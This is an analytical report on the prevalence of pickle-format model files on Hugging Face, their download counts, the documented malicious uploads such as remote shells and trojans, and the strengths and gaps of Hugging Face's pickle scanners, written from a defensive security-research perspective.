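The methods appendix does not explain the difference. It describes a group with "missing files", where the repository only tells users how to get the model through another library, but excluding these repositories would shrink the total and raise the share above 27% rather than lower it to 21%. The difference more likely comes from the group of miscellaneous formats, such as HDF5 and ONNX. The researchers may have counted a repository with a pickle and an HDF5 file as pickle-only in one place and as mixed in the other. This is a guess, so it is safest to give the share as between 21% and 27%.

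In that case, 18% to 24% of popular repositories had a pickle alongside a file in another format. Pickle-only models made up 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

Kellas and colleagues say their 44.9% agrees with earlier estimates of 41% to 55%, citing Casey and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. The 55% is the share of format occurrences. The 41% looks like a slip, since it matches the share of *safetensors* files in the count by Casey and colleagues, where pickle's share was 38%. The agreement doesn't mean much anyway, because one estimate is a share of files, one of occurrences and one of repositories. On the invented hub, those three shares are 20%, 33% and 40%.

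### Popular repositories from the past year

Qin and colleagues also required more than 1,000 monthly downloads, but they included only repositories created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026. They found 10,023 such repositories.

They began with 13 extensions: the seven that Kellas and colleagues used, plus .ckpt, .tar, .zip, two NumPy extensions and .nemo, which belongs to NVIDIA's toolkit for speech and language models. This gave them 10,125 suspected pickle files.

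They then checked whether loading each file involved pickle. For 8,859 files, they accepted a valid pickle result from Hugging Face's own scanner as sufficient. For the other 1,266, the test depended on the file type. They loaded PyTorch files inside an isolated container, opened NumPy files in a mode that refuses pickles, and looked inside NeMo archives for the pickle that NVIDIA's toolkit would load. Of these 1,266 files, 685 needed pickle, 580 did not, and they could not access the last one.

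This left 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 repositories, or 9.3% of the 10,023. The owners of these repositories included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

The 580 rejected files, just under 6% of the suspects, give a rough idea of the error in counting by extension. If a similar proportion of the files that Kellas and colleagues classed as pickle were something else, the 44.9% would fall by two or three points at most. Older repositories could have a different error rate, and the two lists of extensions differ, but only a very large error would bring 44.9% close to 9.3%.

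### How 44.9% and 9.3% can both be right

The 44.9% covers popular repositories of every age, some dating back to 2019, while the 9.3% covers only those from the latest year. A pickle uploaded in 2020 stays on the hub until someone deletes it, so older repositories can keep the overall share high long after most people stop publishing pickles. On the invented hub, 40% of all repositories contain a pickle, but only 14% of the new ones do.

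As a rough estimate, if all 16,661 popular repositories from March 2025 kept their files and stayed popular, and the 10,023 newer ones joined them, about 8,410 of 26,684 repositories would contain a pickle, or 32%. The share would have fallen by 13 points without anyone deleting a file. None of the four groups measured the true figure for 2026. It could be higher or lower, because some of the older repositories will have dropped below 1,000 monthly downloads or lost their pickles, and the calculation leaves out repositories from the spring of 2025.

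Pickle's share of new models does seem to have fallen. The 44.9% is an average over repositories from different years, so the share must have been at least 44.9% in at least one of those years. In the year to June 2026 it was 9.3%, and the differences in method are too small to explain the drop.

It's less clear how much of the decline comes from people changing their habits. An old repository that still had 1,000 monthly downloads in 2025 had stayed in use for years, so it may not be typical of what others published at the same time. The kinds of repository on the hub have also changed. Siddiq and colleagues link a surge of new repositories in April 2025 partly to the release of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, after which people published thousands of repositories for compressed versions in GGUF and similar formats. One popular language model can lead to dozens of new repositories with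 no pickle files, which lowers pickle's share even if people who publish other kinds of models, such as image-recognition models, carry on as before.

A falling share also doesn't mean there are fewer pickles. All 929 repositories were new and had gained a sizeable audience within a year. Kellas and colleagues found that monthly downloads of repositories with pickles were still rising in early 2025.

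Earlier figures don't help much in dating the decline. Applegate and Kellas cite an estimate by the software company Splunk that 80% of openly available models were pickle-based in 2023. They don't say whether this is a share of files or repositories, or whether it covers popular models or all of them. The figures of 38% for March 2024 and 55% for July 2024 don't show that pickle became more common, because the first is a share of files in popular repositories and the second is a share of format occurrences on nearly the whole hub.

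Separating these effects requires applying one method to the same kind of sample at many dates. Guo (2026) presented such a study at a conference on 6 October 2026. It covers 41 formats at 39 points in time, with 10,000 models at each point and 56,533 different models in all. Each model therefore appears about seven times on average, which should show whether owners are removing old pickles or new repositories are outnumbering them. The published abstract describes this design but gives no results.

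## Downloads of pickle models from 2023 to 2026

Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, repositories containing pickles accounted for about four fifths of the downloads of popular Hugging Face models, although they were less than half of the repositories. They put the downloads of repositories with only pickles at more than 400 million a month. These are counts of requests to Hugging Face's servers, many of them from automated systems, so they don't measure how many people loaded a pickle.

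### Ten measurements in two years

Kellas and colleagues recorded model formats and monthly downloads on ten dates. The first seven dates fall between January and October 2023, and their data come from two existing collections of Hugging Face data, PTMTorrent and HFCommunity. The researchers took the other three measurements themselves, in August 2024, November 2024 and March 2025. They studied repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and the number of these grew with each measurement, from 2,296 to 16,661.

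Monthly downloads of pickle models reportedly rose over the period. Some of that rise would have happened whatever formats people preferred, because the group of repositories grew sevenfold. Part of that growth may come from the change of data source, if the two older collections missed some repositories. The series also has a ten-month gap between October 2023 and August 2024, when GGUF was new and spreading.

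Pickle's share of downloads probably fell while the total rose. In January 2023 safetensors was four months old and GGUF did not exist, so repositories offering only those formats could have had only very few downloads. By March 2025 repositories with only safetensors had 12.7% of downloads and those with GGUF had 5.0%. Unless these gains came entirely from other formats without pickle, such as ONNX, pickle's share must have fallen.

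### 1.7 billion or 2.1 billion

The published totals for March 2025 are not fully consistent. Kellas and colleagues give 400 million downloads for pickle-only repositories and 1.70 billion for repositories with both pickle and safetensors. They write in their introduction that repositories with pickle models have over 2.1 billion monthly downloads, the sum of the two figures. But they describe the 1.70 billion line in the chart's caption as repositories with *at least one* pickle. If the caption is right, the 1.70 billion already includes the pickle-only repositories, and the sum counts them twice.

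The 1.70 billion downloads were most likely the total for all repositories with a pickle, not just those with both formats. Kellas and colleagues reported that in the same month pickle-only repositories had 19.1% of downloads and repositories with both formats had 61.4%, or 80.5% together. If 1.70 billion is the 80.5%, pickle-only repositories had about 403 million downloads, which fits the published "over 400 million". If it is the 61.4%, they had about 530 million, which "over 400 million" would be an odd way to describe. Taking 1.70 billion as the 80.5% puts the total for every format at 2.11 billion, which is close to the disputed sum by coincidence.

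On that reading, the downloads divide as follows. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Formats in the repository | Share of repositories | Share of downloads | Monthly downloads | Average per repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, no safetensors | 26.6% | 19.1% | 403 million | 91,000 |
| Pickle and safetensors | 18.3% | 61.4% | 1,297 million | 425,000 |
| Only safetensors | 33.9% | 12.7% | 268 million | 47,000 |
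| GGUF | 17.3% | 5.0% | 106 million | 37,000 |

The first row, which the researchers label "Pickle Only", probably includes some repositories that also contain a model file in another format, such as HDF5, so a few of the 403 million downloads may have been for that format.

Repositories with both pickle and safetensors files averaged nine times as many downloads as those with only safetensors. A few very popular models can greatly raise an average like this. Age probably matters too, since many models with both formats were first released as pickles, and people have had years to use them in their programs.

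### What Hugging Face counts as a download

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the company counts each request for certain files in a repository, called query files, as one download. If it counted every file, one person fetching one model could appear as dozens of downloads. When a repository doesn't specify a library, the usual query file is config.json, a small settings file.

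Hugging Face's download counter includes both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which only ask for details about it, such as its size or whether it has changed. Suppose an engineer's program fetches config.json and the weights, and she then restarts it 20 times. Each restart sends a HEAD request to check whether config.json has changed, then loads the weights from her own disk. The counter goes up by 21, though she downloaded the weights only once. If the weights are a pickle, her computer also runs the pickle each time it loads them, 21 times in all.

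The rule for counting downloads varies by library. Hugging Face mentions pytorch_model.bin as a possible query file, and in that case the counted request is for a pickle. For NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit, every .nemo file counts, and these archives can contain pickles. Every GGUF file also counts, so someone who copies a whole repository with four of them adds four downloads. Hugging Face says most people download only one, so this probably inflates GGUF's 5.0% only a little.

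Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly than model downloads. Its *Datasets Download Stats* page explains that all files requested from one internet address within five minutes count as a single download. The page on models describes no such merging, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* warns that download figures are not deduplicated by user. Customers on the company's most expensive business plan can buy anonymised logs of individual requests for their own models. Outside researchers have only the public totals, so they can't tell which files in a repository people downloaded.

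This matters most for the 1.3 billion downloads of repositories with both formats. A program that prefers safetensors requests config.json and downloads the safetensors file but not the pickle. The counter goes up by one, as it would if the program had downloaded the pickle instead. Someone who copies the entire repository, including the pickle, may still load only the safetensors file.

### Machines that download models

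Many download requests come from software that runs on a schedule or is triggered by other software. In an old Hugging Face forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak asked why a newly uploaded private model already had about 11 downloads when nobody had used it. The reply was that Hugging Face's own service for trying out models on the website raised the counter each time it loaded one. Hugging Face may since have excluded those loads, but many other systems also download models automatically. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, lists automatic software tests, bots and repeated fetching as causes of inflated counts, and says the effect is strongest for small models. A small model is convenient for checking that a program still works, so a test may fetch it again after every change to the code.

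Automated requests probably inflate the download figures for pickle more than those for newer formats. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads on Hugging Face, found that models from before 2023 had a disproportionate number of raw downloads. Its researchers suspect that automatic processes download these models without using them. These models are also the most likely to have started as pickles, because safetensors had barely appeared before 2023. To correct the counts, the researchers included at most one download per user per day, and for some purposes only downloads of models less than a year old. Nobody has published pickle's share of downloads with either correction, but both would probably lower it.

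Automated downloads can still do harm. A test machine that loads a malicious pickle runs the attacker's code just as an engineer's laptop would, and it may hold passwords or access keys. Repeated downloads make the number of people exposed look too large, but every machine that loads the file is still at risk. Only requests that never lead to a load, such as those from a bot collecting settings files, carry no risk from the pickle.

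The count also misses a great deal of use. *The ATOM Report* points out that a large deployment can appear as a single download if a company copies the model to its own computers and never downloads the public version again. Cloud services may also keep copies, and some people get their models from other hubs. A company with its own copy of a pickle model could load it on a thousand servers every day without adding to Hugging Face's total.

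Despite these faults, the count is good evidence of which models are more popular. *The ATOM Report* found that all the other usage data available correlated strongly with Hugging Face's downloads and showed the same trends. But the count doesn't show which file people downloaded from a repository that offered two.

### Between 400 million and 1.7 billion

The 403 million downloads of repositories without safetensors are the more reliable measure of exposure. Most people who used a model from one of these repositories had to load a pickle, because there was no other version. The figure is still not a lower bound, because it includes HEAD requests, requests for config.json that were not followed by a model download, and downloads from the few repositories that had an alternative such as HDF5.

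The figure of 1.70 billion for all repositories with a pickle is better understood as an upper limit on the monthly downloads that could have involved one. The true number depends on how often people downloaded the pickle when safetensors was also available. If they did so one time in ten, the total would be about 530 million, and if they did so half the time, it would be just over a billion. No published measurement shows which is closer.

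The upper limit misses a small share of pickle downloads. Kellas and colleagues did not count .nemo and .ckpt files as pickles, although some are. This can't add much, because their published shares leave at most 7% of downloads for repositories outside the groups in the table. They also left out all repositories with fewer than 1,000 monthly downloads. The limit applies only to downloads, not to how often computers ran pickles, because people can load a file many times after downloading it once.

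### Popular pickles from well-known publishers

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found that 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickles, as were more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. These companies had the staff to convert their files, so a lack of resources probably does not explain why they kept them as pickles.

Google and Intel are unlikely to put malicious code in a model on purpose. A large part of the download total comes from publishers like these, whom users can reasonably trust. Pickle is a risky format, but loading it from such a publisher is much less dangerous than loading a stranger's file, so the total would be a poor estimate of how many people are likely to download a malicious pickle.

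But these models still add to the problem. An attacker who got an access key for one of the accounts could reach a very large number of machines by changing a single file. And as long as popular models come only as pickles, the developers of model-loading tools have to keep supporting the format, and their users get used to loading it. An engineer who loads a Microsoft pickle every day may load one from an unknown account without hesitation.

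Large organisations were still publishing pickles in the following year. Qin and colleagues examined popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found that the most popular pickle-based model, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million monthly downloads. An IBM model had 2.6 million and an NVIDIA model had 1.5 million. The 7.2 million figure is for the whole repository, so it doesn't show how many people downloaded the pickle. Qin and colleagues also relied on Hugging Face's scanner to identify the file as a pickle. The figure is good evidence that a new repository with a suspected pickle can become very popular, but much weaker evidence that millions of machines loaded a pickle.

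### After March 2025

Nobody appears to have published a series of downloads by format that extends past March 2025. The closest substitute is *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used a snapshot from 28 February 2026 to compare the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the least downloaded four fifths. Safetensors was somewhat more common in the popular group, but the association was weak, at 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treat anything below 0.1 as negligible.

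This is compatible with the March 2025 result, in which repositories with only safetensors had few downloads relative to their number. Wu and colleagues recorded whether a repository had safetensors, not whether it also had a pickle, so heavily downloaded repositories with both formats count in favour of safetensors. In March 2025, too, repositories with a safetensors file received at least 74% of downloads. The two samples also differ, because Wu and colleagues left out models less than six months old, repositories smaller than 300 MiB (about 315 megabytes) and those with fewer than two likes.

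Pickles have become much rarer in new repositories, which should reduce their share of downloads as newer models replace older ones. But total downloads of repositories with pickles could keep rising, because programs and automatic tests written years ago still request the same old models.

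## Malicious pickle models found on Hugging Face

Security researchers have repeatedly found malicious pickles on Hugging Face, though not many. The largest survey found about one for every 9,300 repositories. The worst of these files gave an attacker control of any computer that loaded them, while others were harmless demonstrations. No published report names a person or company that lost data because of one.

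### The baller models

In February 2024, the software security company JFrog published an early count of malicious models on Hugging Face in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. JFrog, which scans new uploads to the hub several times a day, had found about 100 models with a harmful payload, meaning code hidden in a file to run on other people's computers. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item about the find, 95% of them were PyTorch models and the rest were Keras. About a fifth opened a remote shell, a connection that lets someone else type commands on the victim's computer.

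One of the malicious models came from a new account called baller423. Its repository, goober2, held a PyTorch file, which JFrog analyzed with Trail of Bits' tool Fickling. When loaded, the file connected the computer to an outside address and gave whoever controlled that address a command line on the computer. The code had one version for Windows and another for other systems.

Some evidence suggested that the uploader was a researcher. The address in the code belonged to KREONET, a South Korean research network. Soon after the goober2 model disappeared, JFrog found the same code, with different addresses, in models from an account called star23. The page for one of them, baller13, had a warning not to download it. JFrog objected that security researchers should not publish working attacks, and that these files connected to real addresses.

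To learn what the uploader wanted, JFrog set up a honeypot, a decoy computer stocked with fake passwords and the programs a data scientist would use. It connected to the uploader's server, but nobody sent a command, and the connection ended after a day. The uploader may have been a researcher who had lost interest or an attacker who recognised the decoy.

Users had reported another star23 model as dangerous, and JFrog took this to mean that they were victims. That's weak evidence, because people can report a model without loading it, after inspecting the file or reading a warning. Hugging Face blocked that model after several reports, though it usually marked such files as unsafe and left them available for download. Best of AI's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* reports that Hugging Face later removed the goober2 model and the others that JFrog had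 flagged. The name has since turned up again in ballr7, one of two models that had gone unflagged until February 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*.

### A search of nearly the whole hub

Zhao and colleagues searched far more widely, running their detection tool, MalHug, for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The search covered the same 705,991 repositories as their survey of formats.

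MalHug checks models without loading them. It lists a pickle's instructions, looks for functions that an attacker could misuse, and converts any suspicious part back into readable code. It then traces how data would move through that code. For example, code that reads private settings and passes them to a network function may be stealing them. MalHug also compares the code with known malicious patterns. Experienced researchers then reviewed the results by hand.

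The hand review mattered because suspicious functions often have ordinary uses. One of them, getattr, fetches part of an object by name. It appeared 3,775 times in models, and the researchers found no malicious uses. The other functions they list for pickles, such as those that run text as code or pass commands to the operating system, appeared only 78 times in total. The researchers judged 76 pickles malicious, so legitimate models probably almost never use these other functions, although the comparison is inexact because one file can use several of them.

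MalHug also found nine malicious dataset loading scripts and 15 malicious Keras models, which brought the total number of malicious models to 91. The files appeared on Hugging Face between March 2022 and June 2024. The user star23 uploaded ten of the models, whose remote shells connected to computers in several countries, including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. These computers may have been relays that hid the uploader's real location.

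The two data thefts that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail used dataset loading scripts, not pickles. These small Python programs ran by default when someone loaded a dataset. One stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser, and the other sent out details of the computer and its running programs.

Zhao and colleagues name no victims and do not report what Hugging Face did about the 91 models. They published the files so that others could study them. Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun found in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (2026) that Hugging Face's specialised model scanners detected these models by the time of their analysis.

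### Fourteen files caught while loading

Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 models in an isolated container, whereas MalHug avoids loading models. They recorded the Python functions each model called and the requests it made to the operating system. They then searched the records for suspicious activity, such as a new network connection or a command to start another program.

The search flagged 86 files, and two of the researchers checked them by hand. They dismissed 72 as harmless, because those files had only opened a connection point on the same computer and closed it at once. The other 14 were malicious by the study's definition:

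| What the file did on loading | Files |
|---|---|
| Opened a remote shell | 9 |
| Opened a web browser and printed a message | 3 |
| Listed the files in a folder | 1 |
| Printed a taunt | 1 |

The nine remote shells used the same code with different addresses. Casey and colleagues don't name the accounts, but the code they published is almost identical to what Zhao and colleagues found in a star23 model. The nine files probably came from the same uploader or someone copying that code. They may be some of the ten star23 models in the MalHug results.

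JFrog, Zhao and colleagues, and Casey and colleagues searched the same hub at around the same time, so their counts of 100, 91 and 14 must overlap to some extent, and adding them together would overstate the total.

Casey and colleagues also checked 383 randomly chosen models by hand and found no malicious ones that their method had missed. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with up to about 0.8% of all the models being malicious. In this collection, that would be roughly 100 files, many more than the 14 they found.

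The researchers told Hugging Face about the security problems and shared the malicious models with "relevant stakeholders". They checked the page of only one remote-shell file. Hugging Face had already flagged that file because it used a function that runs text as code, but did not warn users that the file would give a stranger remote access to their computer.

### Pickles that installed other software

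*From .pth to p0wned*, by the security company Rapid7, describes several PyTorch files that the company found on one Hugging Face account. When loaded, the files ran commands that downloaded and installed a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control a computer. The trojan is more capable than a remote shell, which is useful only while an attacker is at the other end. One file fetched the trojan from the same Hugging Face account, and others fetched it from the attacker's server.

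Rapid7 ran the downloaded program and watched it try to contact a control server, which the attacker had hidden behind an internet company's relay service. The program's settings and the server's login page identified it as VShell, a tool that can run commands, transfer files and work without leaving a program on the disk. Its developer made it for security teams that test their own organisation's defences, but attackers have adopted it, including a group that researchers suspect of working for the Chinese state. Rapid7 doesn't link the Hugging Face files to that group.

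The files could hardly have passed for real models. Two were 495 bytes long, enough for about 120 weights even if they had contained nothing else. Anyone who loaded one would soon have noticed that something was wrong, but the malicious code would already have run. The uploader may have been testing the method or planning to send people to the files some other way.

Hugging Face already showed a warning on these files when Rapid7 examined them. Rapid7 doesn't name any victims or say whether Hugging Face removed the account.

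*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes two files in a Hugging Face repository whose name suggested test weights for LoRA, a method of adapting a model with a small add-on. When Ali loaded the files in a controlled environment, they collected details about the computer and its user, including the list of user accounts and the environment variables, settings that often include access keys. The files also connected to several outside addresses. Ali thought they might be sending the data out, but did not report seeing what they sent. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it when Ali reported it on 5 May 2026.

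### Demonstrations and attacks

Security researchers often upload files that do something visible but harmless, to prove that an attack would work. Some hope for a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a security flaw. JFrog gives the example of a model that opens the calculator on a Mac, and its own researchers also uploaded a demonstration.

The studies distinguish demonstrations from attacks in different ways. JFrog went by what the code did, treating contacting a server or opening a web page as a demonstration, and a remote shell to a real address as potentially malicious. But its post was not entirely consistent. It said its 100 or so models had "real, harmful payloads", and later that most "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bug bounty hunters to get code to run. Both statements can be true only if many of the 100 were working attacks that their makers never meant to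 use.

Zhao and colleagues' reviewers judged that some of the code MalHug flagged came from researchers' experiments and posed no direct harm. But "proof of concept" is one of the main categories in their breakdown of the malicious files, so the 91 models probably include some demonstrations.

Casey and colleagues used the broadest definition. They called a model malicious if it performed any dangerous operation, such as running a command, and they looked for operations that happened without the user's knowledge. This definition includes the file that only printed a taunt. Two of the files that opened a browser contained a joking comment about being "extra sneaky", and the researchers thought the files' makers were testing a method. Leaving out the five trivial payloads reduces the count from 14 to nine. Nambiar and colleagues offer a more useful definition, under which a model is malicious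 if it behaves in unsafe ways beyond what such models normally do.

For someone who loads the file, the uploader's intention matters less than what the code can do. Even a researcher's remote shell gives control of the computer to whoever holds the address, and that could later be someone else. The star23 models therefore belong with the attacks despite their "for research use" labels, but the calculator model doesn't. Rapid7's files are the strongest case for a real attack because they installed a full set of tools for controlling a computer, and the uploader took trouble to hide the server. Ali's find looks like theft, but that is less certain.

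### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Hugging Face does not appear to have published its own count of malicious models. Two companies that scan the hub on its behalf have published figures, but the larger figures are counts of warnings rather than malicious models.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, based on scans of 1.41 million repositories up to 1 April 2025. That is about 3.7% of the repositories if each model had its own. Protect AI flags any code that a model can run, whatever its purpose, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This rule is reasonable for a cautious user, but it means the total can't be used as a count of attacks. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, the company found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code.

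When JFrog became a scanning partner in 2025, it examined every model that Hugging Face's pickle scanning had marked unsafe and concluded that more than 96% were harmless. JFrog was promoting its own scanner at the time, so it had a reason to stress other scanners' mistakes. But the MalHug results also suggest that false alarms are common, since none of the 3,775 uses of getattr in them was found to be malicious.

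JFrog (2026) reports 495 malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025, which is the best recent count. It describes this category as packages deliberately made to cause harm, rather than ones with accidental weaknesses. It doesn't say how many of the 495 were pickles or how many were researchers' tests. Tests may have become more common, because Protect AI started a bug bounty programme for flaws in model files in October 2024 and had received over 200 reports by April 2025.

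JFrog itself warns against judging danger by the number of malicious packages. In an attack on npm, the main site for sharing JavaScript code, eight packages leaked 83,000 passwords and keys. Another npm campaign published about 80,000 packages that did nothing directly harmful to users.

### One in 9,300

Dividing 705,991 repositories by 76 malicious pickles gives the rate of about one in 9,300. But many of those repositories held no pickle, and some held no model at all. The rate depends heavily on what goes into the total:

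| Count | Malicious | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickles found by Zhao and colleagues, among all repositories | 76 | 705,991 | 1 in 9,300 |
| The same pickles, among repositories likely to hold a pickle | 76 | 336,000 to 363,000 | 1 in 4,400 to 4,800 |
| Files found by Casey and colleagues | 14 | 12,973 | 1 in 930 |
| Models of all formats found by JFrog in 2025 | 495 | 1.4 million new models | 1 in 2,800 |

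Casey and colleagues' rate is ten times the first one, but nine of their 14 files carried the same code. Without those nine, the rate would be one in 2,600. They also don't explain how they chose the 12,973 models, so their result may not hold for the rest of the hub. JFrog's rate is approximate too, since some models it caught in 2025 may have been older uploads.

Each of these rates leaves out malicious files that nobody detected. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their list of dangerous functions may be incomplete. They saw no models that disguised their code to avoid this kind of analysis, but could not rule them out. They also could not access about 55,000 restricted models. The rates also exclude files deleted before the search began, such as baller423's. The number of malicious files ever uploaded was therefore higher than 76.

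Users' exposure could depend much more on how often the malicious files were downloaded than on how many there were. Someone who picked 100 repositories at random would have about a 1% chance of getting at least one of the 76 malicious pickles, but most people download well-known models. A malicious file from a new account may have been downloaded only by scanners and researchers. But one in a popular repository could reach more people than the other 75 combined. None of the four main reports gives download counts for its malicious files, so we can't estimate from them how many people loaded one.

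### The fivefold increase

Kellas and colleagues write that one study found the rate of malicious models uploaded to Hugging Face rose fivefold in a year. They appear to be citing Zhao and colleagues, who don't give that figure in their text. Zhao and colleagues describe a trend that fluctuated but generally rose, with the highest shares of malicious files in the first two quarters of 2024. Kellas and colleagues may have calculated the fivefold figure from the published monthly chart.

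According to SiliconANGLE (2025), JFrog reported that people added more than a million models and datasets to Hugging Face in 2024, and that it found 6.5 times as many malicious models as before.

The number of new models on the hub was also growing fast, roughly fourfold in 2024 and by 41% in 2025, according to JFrog's later report. Suppose people upload 250,000 models in one year, ten of them malicious, and a million the next year, 50 of them malicious. The number of malicious models rises fivefold, but their share rises by only a quarter, from one in 25,000 to one in 20,000. If the number of malicious models rose 6.5-fold, as JFrog reported, their share would rise by about 60%. Kellas and colleagues' wording could mean that either the number or the share rose fivefold. A fivefold rise in the share would be a much greater increase in danger.

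The MalHug data also make a rise look steeper than it was, because the search found only files that were still on the hub in 2024. Users and Hugging Face had had two years to find and remove a malicious model from 2022, but only weeks for one from June 2024. The numbers are also small, at 100 malicious models and scripts over 28 months, or fewer than four a month. A single account like star23, with ten models, could double the figure for a quarter.

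Malicious uploads probably increased, since two groups using different methods both saw a rise. But most of the increase may have come from the growth of the hub. JFrog's count of 495 malicious models in 2025 doesn't show a trend, because that was the first year its annual report included a count for Hugging Face.

### Why attackers used pickle

Nobody has interviewed the uploaders, so researchers have had to infer their reasons. Pickle's greatest advantage for an attacker is that the victim only has to load the file. Attacks through other formats face more obstacles. The ONNX attack that Casey and colleagues tested needed the victim's help. Newer versions of Keras require the program that loads a model to contain the code for any custom layer. Hugging Face's transformers library accepts only the weights of TensorFlow models, which blocks the Keras attack for its users.

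JFrog considers PyTorch and Keras models the most dangerous because they are popular and because attackers can copy published methods of running code through them. The remote-shell code spread easily because an uploader only had to change the address it connected to.

Pickles made up 84% of the malicious models in the MalHug results, partly because they were by far the most common format on the hub. Zhao and colleagues also found 15 malicious models among 17,739 Keras files, or about one in 1,200. That makes a Keras file about four times as likely to be malicious as a pickle, although this estimate is based on only 15 models. Attackers seem to have used any format that could run code, and pickle was the one most people loaded.

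A well-known hub gives a stranger's file some credibility, and the people who download models have computers worth breaking into. Their work often requires keys for cloud services, code repositories and Hugging Face, so JFrog stocked its decoy computer with fake ones. Exposed Hugging Face keys, which could let an attacker tamper with trusted models, also tend to keep working. When JFrog searched public software packages in 2025, it found 524 exposed Hugging Face keys, of which 454 were still active, while only a third of the exposed keys for Amazon's cloud service still worked.

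## Hugging Face's pickle scanner

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file and shows the results as labels on its website, but people can usually still download the files it flags. Its main pickle scanner, Picklescan, checks the names of the functions and classes that a pickle imports. It doesn't examine how the pickle uses them, so it raises many false alarms, and it has missed some attacks. Malicious pickles are so rare on the hub that even with a much more accurate scanner, most alarms would be false.

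### From upload to label

Each change to a repository starts new scans, which can take a few minutes, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The company's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* lists three kinds of scan. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, looks for the signatures of known malware. Picklescan checks pickles, and a third scan looks for passwords and access keys.

JFrog describes Picklescan as an open-source program that Hugging Face built with Microsoft. It reads a pickle's instructions without executing them, lists every callable the pickle imports, and checks the names against lists of harmless and dangerous callables. A typical PyTorch weights file imports a harmless function that rebuilds tensors. *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, Picklescan's page on the Python package site PyPI, gives the result for a model called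 totally-harmless-model. The scan finds one dangerous import, eval, a Python function that runs text as code.

The hub shows a pickle's imports next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious. In 2024, Casey and colleagues found that a red label meant an import like eval, while yellow, orange or grey meant a less worrying one. In 2026, Qin and colleagues recorded the labels "safe", "caution" and "unsafe". An import on neither of Picklescan's lists probably leads to "caution". One unsafe file puts a warning on the whole repository, and the warning disappears if the owner removes the file. A file with no malware-scan badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

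The scanner doesn't normally block downloads. According to the security company ReversingLabs, Hugging Face saw three options: ban pickles, do nothing, or allow them but make them as safe as possible. A ban in 2024 would have affected about half the hub's repositories.

The middle ground leaves the decision to the user. Hugging Face warns that the scan is not foolproof and that it maintains its lists of imports "in a best-effort manner". The label appears on the model's page, so an engineer whose program downloads and loads the model in a single call may never see it.

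### Scanners from other companies

Hugging Face has added scan results from several security companies. Protect AI's Guardian scanner checks files in public repositories for attacks through pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's page *Third-party scanner*. JFrog's scanner followed in March 2025. Hugging Face says it is meant to reduce false alarms by analysing the code in a model file rather than treating all such code as malicious. The hub's documentation still listed both companies as of July 2026.

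The antivirus scan has also changed. Cisco, whose security team develops ClamAV, has announced that it provides the scanning for every public file on the hub, and that an updated ClamAV can detect loading risks in formats such as .pt and .pkl. Hugging Face's guide to pickle scanning says that ClamAV does not cover pickle attacks, but that passage predates the announcement. In October 2025 the hub began to show results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs.

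These scanners overlap, so a clean result from all of them is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. ClamAV is one of the programs VirusTotal uses, and VirusTotal (2025) said it was adding support for Picklescan and ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI. The results can also be hard to interpret. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) point out in *SafePickle* that the hub shows a list of imports only for Picklescan and just a verdict for the other scanners.

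### Two malicious models without a warning

In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two malicious models, one of them ballr7, that the hub had not marked as unsafe. Both opened a remote shell to a fixed address. Picklescan processed the files differently from the software that loads them, so dangerous code could run without appearing in the scan results.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. It also changed Picklescan to catch similar files, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like tests of a new method than an active attack.

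This was a quick response, but it depended on an outside company finding the models first. That company, ReversingLabs, used its own commercial scanner, so it had a reason to stress Picklescan's weakness. Still, Hugging Face's decision to change the program suggests that the weakness was real. Picklescan's developers have kept working on it since. The *picklescan* page on piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages, lists 20 new versions between 26 February 2025 and 2 March 2026.

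### What the error rates measure

Casey and colleagues found that the hub had flagged 5,137 (38%) of the 13,466 files in formats they call unsafe. That total includes thousands of NumPy, ONNX and HDF5 files, but the hub's scanner flagged only pickles. The hub had flagged 5,136 (about 60%) of the 8,604 pickle files.

The 60% doesn't measure how many attacks the scanner caught, because almost all of these files were harmless and a yellow or grey flag could simply mean that a file had an ordinary import. It does suggest gaps in the scanning, since nearly every PyTorch file imports something and 3,160 of these files had no flag. Coverage seems to have improved. In the 2026 data from Qin and colleagues, 8,859 of 9,544 pickle-based files, or 93%, had a valid result from Hugging Face's scanner.

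Kellas and colleagues collected 84 files known to be malicious to measure how many attacks scanners miss. ModelScan missed nine of them (10.7%) and wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless models (6.3%). Casey and colleagues' tool, which monitors what a model does while loading, raised no false alarms but missed 40 of the 84 because its list of suspicious operations was short.

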